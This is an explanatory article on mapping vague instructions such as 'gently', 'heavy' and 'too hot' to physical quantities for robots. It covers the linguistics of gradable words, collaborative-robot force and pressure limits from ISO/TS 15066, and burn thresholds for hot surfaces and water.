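# Calibrating vague evaluative terms to physical magnitudes for robots

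## What vague physical words leave open

People who tell robots how to move mostly use ordinary words for force, speed, distance and temperature, such as "gently", "slowly", "close" and "hot", but robots need numbers. Calibration means adjusting the mapping from words to physical magnitudes until the robot's behaviour matches what speakers mean. The work draws on robot control and on linguistics, which has a long literature on words like "hot" and "heavy". Calibration matters most where a robot touches a person, because a wrong number can hurt them.

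A person with limited mobility might tell an assistive robot arm, "wipe my arm gently with warm water, and not too fast". A human carer would start right away, but the robot's software needs a value for each item in the right-hand column below.

| Words in the instruction | Numbers they omit |
|---|---|
| wipe my arm | start and end of each stroke (cm), number of strokes, area of cloth on the skin (cm²) |
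| gently | force pressing into the skin and force dragging along it (newtons, N), how quickly the force builds up (N per second), stiffness, meaning how much force the arm adds for each centimetre it is off its path (N/cm) |
| with warm water | temperature at the skin (°C), amount of water in the cloth (ml) |
| not too fast | speed along the skin and speed of approach through the air (cm/s), acceleration (cm/s²) |

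A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple, so the plausible range of forces for "gently" is not large, but a robot can still press too hard or too lightly. In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) built an arm that washes, rinses and dries a person in bed. They point out that too much force causes discomfort or injury and too little leaves the skin unwashed, so "as lightly as possible" is not a safe translation of "gently". "Warm" is just as hard to translate. For the images that trained their system to recognise wet skin, they kept the water at room temperature, about 20 °C, to match what they expected in use, but few bathers would call that warm against skin at 36.6 °C.

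Trained people fill these gaps without figures. Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, recorded three clinicians bathing six volunteers, with 65 pressure sensors in each glove. Each of the 128 recordings is labelled "mild" or "strong" pressure. The clinicians had no guideline for either label and used their own judgement. They used only mild pressure on the face. The gloves measured the force in newtons, but the labels don't guarantee that one clinician's "strong" was harder than another's "mild".

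Vague words can also leave gaps when a robot tells people what it is about to do. *CoRI* (2025), which deals with this kind of communication, includes a description of an arm wipe at "a constant low speed" with gradually increasing pressure, but gives no figure for the speed or the pressure.

### Scales, thresholds and comparison classes

Linguists call "hot", "heavy" and "fast" gradable words. Bylinina, Tikhonov and Garmash (2021), in *Old BERT, New Tricks*, illustrate the usual test: Mary can be taller than John, or very tall, but 7 cannot be more prime than 3. To interpret a gradable word, a listener needs a scale (an ordered line of values, such as temperature in degrees), a threshold (the value at which the word begins to apply) and usually a comparison class (the set of things against which the speaker is judging). In standard form:

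"x is hot" is true when temperature(x) > θ(C)

Here θ is the threshold and C is the context, including the comparison class. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "tall" similarly, as "whose height exceeds t" with t left open, whereas "taller than 173 cm" sets t to 173 cm.

The formula separates the stable part of the meaning from the part that changes. Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* sets out two main analyses, and in one of them the adjective itself contributes only the relation between a thing and a value on the scale, while the threshold introduces the vagueness. That would explain why comparatives are sharp. If Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm, Kim is taller than Lee, although it would be odd to call Kim "tall compared to Lee". A robot benefits from the same asymmetry. "Gentler than that" supplies a reference value, the force of the last stroke, and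 any lower force satisfies the instruction, which leaves open how much lower the force should be.

How might a context produce a threshold? Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, use an explicit rule, which Schmidt and colleagues had fitted in 2009 to the way people use "tall":

T(C) = Max − k × (Max − Min)

Max and Min are the largest and smallest values in the comparison class, and k is about 0.29, so whatever falls in the top 29% of the range counts as tall, or big. Suppose the rule also holds for "heavy", as was already assumed for "big". If the cups on a table weigh between 200 and 500 grams, a heavy cup starts at 500 − 0.29 × 300 = 413 grams. If the sofas in a warehouse weigh between 30 and 90 kilograms, a heavy sofa starts at 72.6 kilograms. The same rule therefore sets the threshold for "heavy" about 175 times higher for the sofas than for the cups.

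A single unusually heavy object can distort the rule. Adding a 1.5-kilogram cast-iron mug to the table raises the threshold to 1,123 grams, so no ordinary cup counts as heavy any more. Choosing the comparison class is also hard. Pezzelle and Fernández trained neural networks to judge sentences such as "the white rectangle is a big rectangle" against pictures of coloured shapes, where guessing gives 50%. Their two better networks scored 93% and 94% when the comparison class was the whole picture, but fell to 88% and 78% when it was only shapes of the same kind.

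Even with the class settled, the threshold is not sharp. People disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is "tall", and no fact about his height settles it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science models this by treating the threshold as random, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that "tall" applies then rises smoothly from about 16% at 175 cm to 50% at 180 cm and about 84% at 185 cm. (Fuller probabilistic models also work out how a listener infers the threshold from what a speaker chose to say.) Pezzelle and Fernández get a similar spread by varying k from picture to picture, mostly between 0.16 and 0.42. For the cups, that range of k puts the threshold for "heavy" between 374 and 452 grams.

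Some of this spread comes from differences between people. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old differ on who counts as old, and people's own height partly influences whom they call tall. The rest comes from the word itself. Warming bathwater by a tenth of a degree never seems to turn it from warm to hot, yet enough tenths do. Philosophers call this puzzle the sorites, after the Greek for "heap". People can leave it unsolved, but a robot heating the water has to stop at some temperature.

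Some physical words are less vague. Kennedy separates relative adjectives like "heavy" from absolute ones. Some absolute adjectives, such as "dry", "straight" and "empty", require the maximum on a scale, while others, such as "wet" and "bent", require only some amount of the property. The test for a maximum is whether the word can follow "completely", as "dry" can and "heavy" cannot. So "dry my arm" specifies when to stop, which is when no water is left, or almost none in practice, but "wipe gently" does not.

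Degree words such as "slightly", "very" and "extremely" move the threshold along the scale. Bylinina and colleagues note that Mary needs far less height to be "somewhat tall" than to be "extremely tall". Degree words give the order of these thresholds but not the distances between them. Kennedy notes that "slightly" tends to mean "slightly too" when it modifies open-ended words like "heavy", and "too" works differently.

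### What "too" adds

"Too hot" does not mean "very hot". A drink can be only lukewarm and still be too hot for a medicine that has to stay cold. Meier (2003), in *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That*, analysed "too" as a comparison between the value a thing actually has and the highest value that some purpose allows:

"x is too hot to P" is true when temperature(x) > the highest temperature at which P is still possible

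P is the purpose, such as drinking, holding, or storing in a plastic box. A pot of soup may be too hot to drink, cool enough to carry by its handles, and much too hot to put away in the fridge. Each purpose has its own temperature limit, so a robot that stores a single value for "too hot" will be wrong about at least one of them.

Speakers often leave the purpose unsaid. *Ingredients of excess* (Erlewine and Nguyen 2022), a study of the Vietnamese word *quá*, gives the example "I can only lift 15kg. This box is too heavy." Listeners infer that the purpose is lifting and that the limit is 15 kilograms. Vietnamese also has a construction, with *quá* after the adjective, that needs no purpose. It means that the value exceeds some standard and that exceeding it is bad for somebody. A bather who cries "too hot!" halfway through a wash may mean something closer to this. The useful response is to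 cool the water before looking for a purpose.

"Enough" sets a lower limit. *When just enough is too much* (Erlewine, 2024) gives the example of a town that lets people drive from 18 to 70, where Fred is old enough at 18 and too old above 70. Wiping force also has two limits, since a wipe is hard enough once the soap comes off and too hard once it hurts. A person who says "gently" presumably wants a force between the two, nearer the lower limit. "Not too fast" sets only an upper limit, so an arm that never moves would satisfy it if the phrase were taken literally.

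Linguists still disagree over whether "too" means exceeding a maximum. Erlewine (2025), in *On the role of causation in sufficiency and excess*, holds that this account fails in certain edge cases and defines "too" by cause instead. By this definition, a thing is too hot to touch when its temperature is enough by itself to prevent touching. The sun is therefore too hot to touch, even though its distance would also prevent it. This example is awkward for the maximum account because the sun is too far away to touch at any temperature, so there is no maximum temperature to exceed. The two accounts give the same threshold for most household instructions, but they differ when something else also blocks the action. For example, a jar can be both too heavy for a robot's arm and out of its reach, in which case emptying the jar solves only the weight problem.

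### Vague, ambiguous or uncertain

A robot can fail on "wipe my arm gently" for reasons that have nothing to do with thresholds. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that robotics papers use these three terms almost interchangeably, and they found only one earlier study of service robots that kept all three apart. Their own examples make the difference plain:

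- Ambiguity: "Pick up the apple on the table", when there are several apples. The words fit more than one object.
- Uncertainty: "Pick up the toy car from under the table", when the car is out of the camera's view. The meaning is clear and the robot lacks a fact about the scene.
- Vagueness: "Clean this table thoroughly". The robot can see the table and knows which one it is, and "thoroughly" still has no definite boundary.

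A single instruction can combine these problems. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about which table is meant and vague about the distance. In the bathing instruction, "my arm" could mean the left or the right, and the robot may be unsure whether its cloth is on skin or on a sleeve. Even if both of these were settled, "gently" would still be vague.

Ambiguity, uncertainty and vagueness are worth keeping apart in practice because they have different remedies. A robot can resolve ambiguity by asking "which apple?" and uncertainty by moving its camera, but neither produces a number for "thoroughly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between borderline cases that better means of inquiry would settle and absolute ones that no inquiry can settle. For example, a better thermometer will establish that the bathwater is at 36.2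 °C and not 35.8 °C, but not whether 36.2 °C is warm.

Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* treats the two as distinct phenomena that need different analytical tools. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead counts vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball bat, are far apart. For robots, this closeness matters more than whether vagueness is classed as ambiguity, because a robot that gets a vague word slightly wrong presses a little too hard and can be corrected by degrees, while one that resolves an ambiguity wrongly brings the wrong object. Methods for one problem do not automatically work for the other. Sun and colleagues observe that KnowNo, a framework in which a robot asks for help when several actions remain plausible, handles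 ambiguity and uncertainty but does not address vagueness.

### Two routes from words to motion

Suppose the robot knows which arm, and sees it clearly. There are two main ways to get from "gently" to a movement.

One approach is to have a language model write parameters for a conventional controller. The model receives the instruction and a list of the controller's settings, and it returns values, such as a force of 4 N and a speed of 5 cm/s (made-up figures). An engineer can read, cap or correct these values before the robot moves. Researchers can also study this step without a robot. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, turn ten intensity words into numeric allocations, though so far without human answers for comparison.

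The other route is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, typically small changes in the hand's position many times a second. This route need not include any line of text or code that converts "gently" to 4 N. The force on the skin results from the motion, and the word affects that force only to the extent that training linked them. To change what "gently" does, engineers usually have to retrain the network or alter its output before it reaches the motors.

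On either route, a controller at the bottom turns targets into motor commands. A position controller measures how far the hand is from its target and drives the motors to close the gap. If someone's forearm is in the way, it pushes harder. A force controller compares measured force with target force and moves in or out until they agree. Lakshmipathy and colleagues saw the difference on a mannequin. When they replayed the clinicians' movements without feedback, the robot hand often lost contact or pressed too hard, because the mannequin did not quite match its computer model. They then put a pressure-sensing glove on the robot hand and had it move toward the body until the total pressure matched the clinician's recording, and back off if the pressure went over. Madan and colleagues use impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring when something pushes it off its path. How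 hard the contact feels then also depends on stiffness, speed and the mass behind the hand.

None of these controllers can detect a poorly chosen target value. If "gently" is set to 20 N and that is too much force for the task, even a perfect force controller will press at 20 N every time.

Engineers therefore have to choose the number at an earlier stage. They first decide which quantity the word describes, because "gently" could refer to force, pressure or speed at contact. Then they choose the scale, since a "heavy" box may be heavy for the person or for the robot. Only after that does it make sense to set a first number, which can come from a language model or from training. They set a cautious limit on the side where a mistake would do more harm, and can then adjust the number toward what a particular user means by the word. The mapping needs adjusting again for each new robot, because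 different fingers and motors turn the same setting into a different touch. Finally, they test the result using people's judgement of the motion as well as sensor readings, since an arm can hold its target force exactly and still not feel gentle.

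## Choosing the quantity that "gentle" refers to

"Gently" can refer to several physical quantities, and keeping one of them low does not keep the others low. An arm can approach slowly and then lean on a person with its full strength. It can also press with only a few newtons and put all of them through the corner of a metal gripper. These are the main candidates:

| Quantity | Formula | Unit | Harm or discomfort it tracks best |
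|---|---|---|---|
| Steady force | F | N | crushing, strain on deeper tissue |
| Pressure | p = F / A, where A is the contact area | N/cm² | pain at one spot, cuts |
| Impact speed | v | m/s | how hard a given arm hits, alarm at its approach |
| Kinetic energy | E = ½mv² | joules (J) | bruises, broken bones |
| Impulse | J = ∫F dt, or force × time if the force is constant | N·s | being pushed off balance |
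| Jerk | change in acceleration per second | m/s³ | startle, jolts, spilled drinks |

In the energy formula, m is the effective mass, the mass that a moving robot arm presents at the point of contact. Jerk describes motion through the air, and the matching quantity during contact is how quickly the force builds up, in newtons per second.

Startle is easy to overlook because a movement can be harmless and still frightening, and a cap on force alone would not prevent it. Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, worked with physical therapists, who tell a patient what they are about to do and then begin at once, so that the patient can feel how gentle "gently" is. The researchers expect that suddenly moving a patient's leg with a robot would cause discomfort or fright.

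### One bump, measured several ways

Suppose a robot arm bumps into someone's hand. The soft tissue compresses like a spring until the arm and the hand are moving at the same speed, and the force peaks at that moment. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the peak from an energy balance. Call the arm's effective mass m_R, the hand's mass m_H and the stiffness of the contact k. The arm arrives with kinetic energy ½m_R v². Momentum is conserved, so at full compression the arm and hand share the speed v × m_R / (m_R + m_H), and together they have less kinetic energy than the arm brought. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

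μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

That energy is now in the compressed tissue, which stores F² / 2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the main industrial safety specification's values for the hand: a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m). The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg tool counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass of the hand and arm is then 0.566 kg, and at 0.25 m/s the peak force is 0.25 × √(0.566 × 75,000), or about 52 N.

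Whether 52 N hurts depends on the area of skin it presses on. Through a flat pad touching 5 cm² of skin, it produces an average pressure of about 10 N/cm². Over 1 cm², the pressure is 52 N/cm², and through an edge 1 mm wide and 1 cm long, it is about 520 N/cm². A force sensor in the robot's wrist would give the same reading in all three cases.

The other quantities also conflict. The arm carries 0.31 J, but the hand's tissue has absorbed only 0.018 J when the force peaks, because the hand is light and moves out of the way. The impulse up to that moment is 0.14 N·s. A soft stroke of 2 N that lasts one second delivers 2 N·s, fourteen times as much, so a cap on impulse would rule out the stroke and allow the bump. Yet the bump is far more abrupt, since its force peaks in about 4 milliseconds.

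If the hand is lying on a table and cannot recoil, the reduced mass becomes the arm's full 10 kg and the peak force rises to 217 N, more than four times the force on a free hand at the same speed. Doubling the arm's effective mass to 20 kg adds less than 1 N to the peak force on a free hand but raises the force on the trapped one to about 306 N. These figures are all estimates, because real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the impact.

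Energy combines mass and speed in a single measure, but Zanella and colleagues explain why it predicts pain badly. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but the needle produces more than 1,000 N/cm² and a sharp pain, while the ball stays below 50 N/cm² and causes a dull pain or none. Energy predicts serious injury better, and researchers have estimated the energy that fractures a skull. There is little evidence for mild injuries, because most of the data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. A limit on total energy also doesn't restrict how quickly the arm delivers it, so a robot within the limit can still make a sudden, dangerous movement.

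### Limits for each part of the body

Robot safety engineers have settled on limiting both force and pressure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO kept them unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot applications. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the same limits and explains where they came from.

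The table below compares some of them with the peak force that the formula gives for the same 10 kg arm at 0.25 m/s, using the standard's mass and stiffness for each body region.

| Body region | Peak force of the bump (N) | Force limit, sustained contact (N) | Pressure limit, sustained contact (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 120 | 65 | 110 |
| Chest | 112 | 140 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 71 | 110 | 140 |
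| Lower arm and wrist | 65 | 160 | 180–190 |
| Hand and fingers | 52 | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thigh and knee | 166 | 220 | 220–250 |

Sustained contact means that the robot has trapped or is pressing on a body part. For a knock lasting under half a second, the limits are twice as high, except on the head and face, where they stay the same. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the example of the back of the hand, where the limit is 280 N for the first half second and 140 N afterwards. So an arm moving at 0.25 m/s stays within the force limits for every body part in the table except the face, where it exceeds the limit by 85%. DGUV advises engineers to lay out the workspace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head.

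The edge from the earlier example shows why a force limit isn't enough. Its force of 52 N is less than a fifth of the 280 N allowed for a brief knock on the hand, but its pressure of 515 N/cm² is well above the 380 to 400 N/cm² allowed on the back of the hand. A pressure limit isn't enough either, because a large padded surface can push hard while the pressure at any point stays close to zero. DGUV warns that such a push can overload deeper tissue or knock a person over. A robot that exceeds either limit fails the assessment.

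Sources disagree about how the force and pressure limits interact. Zanella and colleagues treat the listed forces as values for a contact area of 1 cm² or less. They suggest raising the permitted force for larger areas, so that 2 cm² would allow twice the speed. DGUV gives the force limits a separate origin and applies them whatever the area. The figures fit DGUV's account better, since 190 N/cm² over 1 cm² would come to 190 N, but the force limit for the hand is 140 N. DGUV's rule is also safer for a robot that touches people, because a bigger pad permits more speed only until the force reaches its own limit.

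The pressure limits come from measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. As DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes, they slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against each point and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The limit for each point is the third quartile of those values, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it. An arm that stays just under the limit is unlikely to injure anyone, but most people would not call its touch gentle.

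The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV took them from a review of 180 published sources and set them below the level of even minor injury. The doubling for brief contact also comes from earlier literature, which supports a factor of at least two. DGUV considers all of these values cautious enough but says more research is under way. A later report, DGUV (2019), assigns the pressure limits to fairly sharp surfaces and the force limits to blunt ones, and hypothesizes that people feel pain at lower forces when the contact area is smaller.

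None of these figures were designed for a bathing robot. The scope of ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The final draft, ISO (2024), describes the people around the robot as working adults and marks Annex M as informative, meaning it offers guidance rather than requirements. An engineer can still use the figures for a care robot, but only as upper bounds, since a frail person may bruise or feel pain well below them. The figures also leave out the sideways drag of a cloth on skin. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts in general, has a separate group for sliding contact. It also limits energy per unit of area, to 0.18 J/cm² for the mildest group of impacts.

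Engineers who check these limits on a real robot need fast sensors. According to the formula, a bump against a free hand lasts about 9 milliseconds, so a sensor that takes a reading every 10 milliseconds could miss it. DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings a second. It also asks testers to fix the measuring device in place, which makes it behave like a trapped hand and gives a higher reading than a free hand would receive.

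### Fruit that bruises and skin that likes slow strokes

Fruit can't report pain, so researchers who study bruising measure the damage afterwards. A common method is to drop a fruit from a known height and see how high it bounces. The energy it absorbs is:

E = m × g × (drop height − bounce height)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². A 200-gram apple that falls 20 cm and bounces 5 cm has absorbed about 0.29 J. Bruise volume grows roughly in proportion to the absorbed energy, and researchers compare varieties by bruise volume per joule. This ratio changes with ripeness and temperature, even within one variety.

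This matters for a gripper because two fruits can absorb different amounts of energy from the same squeeze. If both behave like springs, a 10 N squeeze puts twice as much energy into a fruit that is half as stiff. A robot that learned "gently" as 10 N on firm tomatoes will therefore be rougher on ripe ones. (Bruising from a long squeeze need not follow the same rule as bruising from a drop.)

Speed affects how pleasant a stroke on the skin feels. Hairy skin contains slow nerve fibres, called C-tactile fibres, that respond most strongly to a light stroke moving at about 1 to 10 cm/s. When experimenters brush people's forearms at different speeds with the same force, people on average rate speeds in this range as the most pleasant, and ratings fall for faster and slower strokes. The pattern is clearer in group averages than in individuals, and the experiments used a soft brush rather than a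 wet flannel, so the range is only a starting point for a bathing robot. Still, stroking speed, like wiping force, can be too low as well as too high, and a robot arm that moves very slowly for safety may feel less gentle.

### How people act on "softly"

Another approach is to ask people to act out the words. Tejwani and colleagues had ten people, aged 21 to 32, hold the end of a robot arm and move it to match short phrases while a sensor recorded the force. Of the 42 phrases each person received, the first six were plain directions such as "left", and the rest could add a word for manner, as in "smoothly right" or "backward quickly". The vocabulary had 18 directions and 12 manner words, including "softly", "lightly" and "harshly". In a second task, the robot moved with forces of 0.5 to 15 N for one to four seconds, and the participants described what they felt in the same vocabulary.

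Tejwani and colleagues represent each push as impulse. By Newton's second law, impulse equals the object's change in momentum, so it combines the direction, strength and duration of the push. That suits words like "softly forward", which seem to concern all three. But the total impulse can't distinguish a push of 2 N for three seconds from a push of 6 N for one second, since both add up to 6 N·s. They therefore keep the whole curve of impulse over time, with 256 points over four seconds. Its slope at any point is the force at that moment. A simpler method that used only the total did substantially worse at reproducing people's pushes, but it also used a weaker learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the curve itself helped.

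A neural network was trained on these recordings to turn phrases into pushes and pushes into phrases. The version that named pushes most accurately scored 0.78 for similarity between its phrases and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. That score is the average of a direction score and a manner score. The manner score was 0.58, so the direction score must have been about 0.98. The network identified the direction of a push almost perfectly but was much less accurate at recovering words like "softly".

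The researchers also note that the same phrase, such as "gently left", could correspond to remarkably different forces from different users. They rescaled the recordings to even out differences in strength, which helped the network learn that "softly" belongs low in a person's range. But because of this rescaling, the network did not learn a fixed number of newtons for "softly". The participants were also pushing a robot arm, and how softly a person pushes the arm need not match how softly they want it to touch them.

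The study makes a good case that impulse describes what people do when they hear a phrase. It doesn't justify using impulse as a safety limit, and the bump against the hand is a reason to avoid using it that way.

### Listening for a rough grasp

Sometimes a robot can't measure the relevant quantity. A hand with several jointed fingers, for example, often has no practical way to set or read its grip force directly. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) instead used a soft toy that makes a noise when squeezed too hard. They counted a grasp as rough if the microphone on the robot's hand picked up a sound above a set level.

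The robot made 1,500 grasps over 25 hours, using its thumb and middle finger. After each one, it tried to lift the toy and hold it for four seconds. About a quarter of the grasps (364) were both quiet and firm enough to hold the toy. Another 609 were quiet but failed, as one would expect when the fingers barely squeeze. A robot trained only to avoid noise could therefore succeed without picking anything up.

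Nakahara and Calandra therefore trained a network to predict how likely each possible grasp was to hold and how likely it was to stay quiet. The network used camera images, fingertip touch sensors and the planned movement. The robot then chose the grasp most likely to hold among those with at least a 95% predicted chance of being quiet. In 100 real attempts with each method, the rate of grasps that were both firm and quiet was 17% higher than for a version without touch and 44% higher than for random grasps. Touch helped mainly in predicting whether the grasp would hold. The position of the fingers already gave a lot of information about whether it would be quiet.

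The team tested the sound label on one toy, and the label would miss damage to something like a strawberry, which makes no noise when a robot's finger pierces it. It is also yes or no, so a grasp just below the noise threshold counts as fully gentle. Some of the noise seems to have come from the robot's fingers colliding when they weren't holding the toy, and the microphone could not distinguish this from a squeeze.

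The best stand-in found for force that doesn't depend on sound was the gap between the fingertips' commanded position and where they stopped. If an object is in the way, the fingers stop short, and the harder they push, the larger the gap. As the gap grew, the network predicted a firmer hold and a lower chance of a quiet grasp. Most robot hands can measure this gap without extra hardware, but converting it to newtons would require knowing how stiff the fingers are.

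### Limit everything that could do harm

Starting from the possible harm is more useful than starting from the word "gentle". The designer identifies who or what the robot could hurt or damage, then sets a limit on every quantity that could cause that harm.

| Instruction | What could go wrong | Quantities to limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Wipe my arm gently" | sore skin, a bruised or trapped arm, a fright | pressure, total force, sideways drag, approach speed, how quickly force builds up |
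| "Pick the strawberries gently" | crushed or bruised flesh | pressure, absorbed energy |
| "Hand me the tea gently" | a spill, a knock to the hand | jerk, speed, force at contact |

Each limit then restricts the movement, and the strictest one applies. For example, the arm wipe could have limits of 10 N of force and 5 N/cm² of pressure, which are made-up values far below the industrial ones. With the standard's values for a forearm and the same 10 kg robot, the force limit allows an approach at 3.9 cm/s if the arm is free to move. If the arm is resting on a mattress, the safe assumption is that it can't recoil, which lowers the speed to 1.6 cm/s. If a fold in the cloth then puts all the force on 1 cm² of skin, the pressure limit allows only 5 N, and the approach has to slow to 0.8 cm/s. The calculation ignores the cushioning of the cloth, so a test on the real robot might justify going faster.

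Once the cloth is on the skin, 0.8 cm/s would be slower than the strokes people tend to like. The robot can speed up to perhaps 3 cm/s along the arm, as long as it keeps force and drag within their limits. So even this one use of "gently" requires at least two speeds, one for bringing the cloth to the skin and one for wiping.

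## Choosing the quantity and limit for "too hot"

Each purpose sets its own limit for "too hot", and the quantity to measure can change with it.

| Purpose | Too hot above | Quantity to measure | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding bare metal for a minute | 51 °C | surface temperature | burns |
| Holding wood for a minute | 60 °C | surface temperature | burns |
| Resting a small area of skin on any material for 8 hours | 43 °C | surface temperature | burns |
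| Washing at a hospital tap | 45 °C | water temperature at the tap | scalds |
| Drinking | 65 °C | temperature of the drink | damage to the gullet |
| Sitting in a room | +0.5 on a comfort scale from −3 to +3 | air temperature, radiant heat, humidity, air speed, clothing, activity | discomfort |
| Keeping food in a fridge | 4 °C | temperature inside the food | growth of bacteria |

The limits for touching come from CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a guide from a European standards body for electrical equipment. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* gives the hospital's target as 45 °C and its cut-off as 50 °C. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes drinks above 65 °C as probably carcinogenic, and the US Department of Agriculture advises keeping fridges at or below 40 °F (4 °C).

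The room limit uses the predicted mean vote, an estimate of how warm or cold a group of people would rate a room, where 0 is neutral. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, the comfort standard ASHRAE 55 accepts values from −0.5 to +0.5, though an earlier study allowed −0.7 to +0.7.

The limits for touching and washing are set to prevent injury and are well above what most people find pleasant. A robot that kept bathwater just under 45 °C would avoid most scalds, but the bath would still be uncomfortably hot.

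### Temperature, time and material

A burn depends on how hot the skin gets and how long it stays hot. Most burn limits go back to experiments that Moritz and Henriques published in 1947 on pig skin, which is very similar to human skin. *"Streets of Fire" revisited*, a study of burns from hot pavements, summarises their times for a second-degree burn as 6 hours at 44 °C, 15 minutes at 50 °C, 5 seconds at 60 °C and 2 seconds at 65 °C. The hospital study cites the same work for 9 minutes at 49 °C, which doesn't fit with 15 minutes at 50 °C, so an engineer should use the shorter times.

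The Arrhenius equation combines temperature and time. For skin at a constant temperature, it is:

Ω = A × t × exp(−E / RT)

Ω is the accumulated damage, which becomes irreversible at 1. The time t is in seconds, T is the skin temperature in kelvin, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol·K). *A Dosimetric Reappraisal of the Photobiomodulation Literature*, a review of light therapy, gives the usual values for skin as A = 3.1 × 10⁹⁸ per second and E = 627,000 J/mol. With these values, irreversible damage takes about 12 minutes at 50 °C but only 6 minutes at 51 °C.

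The skin doesn't immediately reach the temperature of the object it touches. When two thick bodies meet, the surface between them settles at a weighted average of their temperatures:

T_contact = (e_skin × T_skin + e_object × T_object) / (e_skin + e_object)

The weight e is thermal effusivity, which measures how readily a material gives up or absorbs heat at its surface. It is the square root of the product of thermal conductivity, density and specific heat capacity. CENELEC lists this product for common materials. The value for skin gives an effusivity of about 1,517 W·s^½/(m²·K). The table below applies the formula to objects at 60 °C and skin at 33 °C, the starting temperature in *Transport lattice models of heat transport in skin*.

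| Material at 60 °C | Effusivity, W·s^½/(m²·K) | Contact temperature | Burn threshold for one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 480 | 39.5 °C | 60 °C |
| Plastic (average) | 700 | 41.5 °C | 60 °C |
| Glass | 1,230 | 45 °C | 56 °C |
| Steel | 12,770 | 57 °C | 51 °C |
| Aluminium | 21,930 | 58 °C | 51 °C |

An aluminium pan can burn skin at a touch when a wooden spoon at the same temperature would not. Cooler skin makes little difference with metal. *Material Recognition via Heat Transfer Given Ambiguous Initial Conditions* (2020) measured average finger temperatures of 28.5 to 29.5 °C, which would lower the contact temperature to about 36 °C for oak but leave it at about 58 °C for aluminium.

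The formula is useful for comparing materials but unsafe for setting limits on poor conductors. Touching bare metal at 51 °C for one minute is enough to burn skin, which for aluminium corresponds to a contact temperature of about 50 °C. According to the formula, oak would need to be at 103 °C to produce the same contact temperature, but its actual one-minute burn threshold is 60 °C. CENELEC warns that calculated thresholds for very poor conductors are systematically too high.

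Measured thresholds are therefore the better basis. ISO (2006) provides them in ISO 13732-1, its standard on skin contact with hot surfaces. The figures for short contacts come from the engineer Siekmann, who heated different materials until an instrument that imitates skin reached the burn temperatures of Moritz and Henriques. The figures for long contacts come directly from their 1947 experiments. The short-contact thresholds are ranges because skin thickness, sweat and the force of the touch vary.

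The contact time to assume depends on who might touch the object. CENELEC recommends assuming 0.5 to 1 second for an adult who touches something by accident, 1 to 4 seconds for an elderly person and 15 seconds for a child under two. A care robot should therefore use a lower temperature limit than a factory robot for the same pan.

ISO 13732-1 doesn't cover contact with 10% or more of the body's skin, so it can't supply a limit for a bath. For water on a smaller area, CENELEC advises using the lower end of the range for bare metal. This limit is stricter than water's effusivity would suggest, presumably because moving water keeps bringing heat to the skin.

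### What a robot can sense

An infrared camera measures the heat radiation from a surface, so a robot can check a pan before touching it. But it doesn't measure the tea inside an insulated mug or the middle of a roast, which need a probe. It can also be badly wrong about shiny metal. Polished metal emits little radiation of its own and reflects radiation from the room. If the camera treats every surface as a perfect emitter, its reading is roughly:

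T_reading⁴ = ε × T_object⁴ + (1 − ε) × T_room⁴

Temperatures are in kelvin, and ε is emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off. Wood has an emissivity of about 0.9 and polished aluminium 0.1 or less. In a room at 21 °C, wood at 60 °C reads about 57 °C but aluminium at 60 °C reads only about 26 °C, so the more dangerous object looks cooler to the camera. Reflections can cause the opposite error, making a cold steel pan look hot when it reflects a glowing hob.

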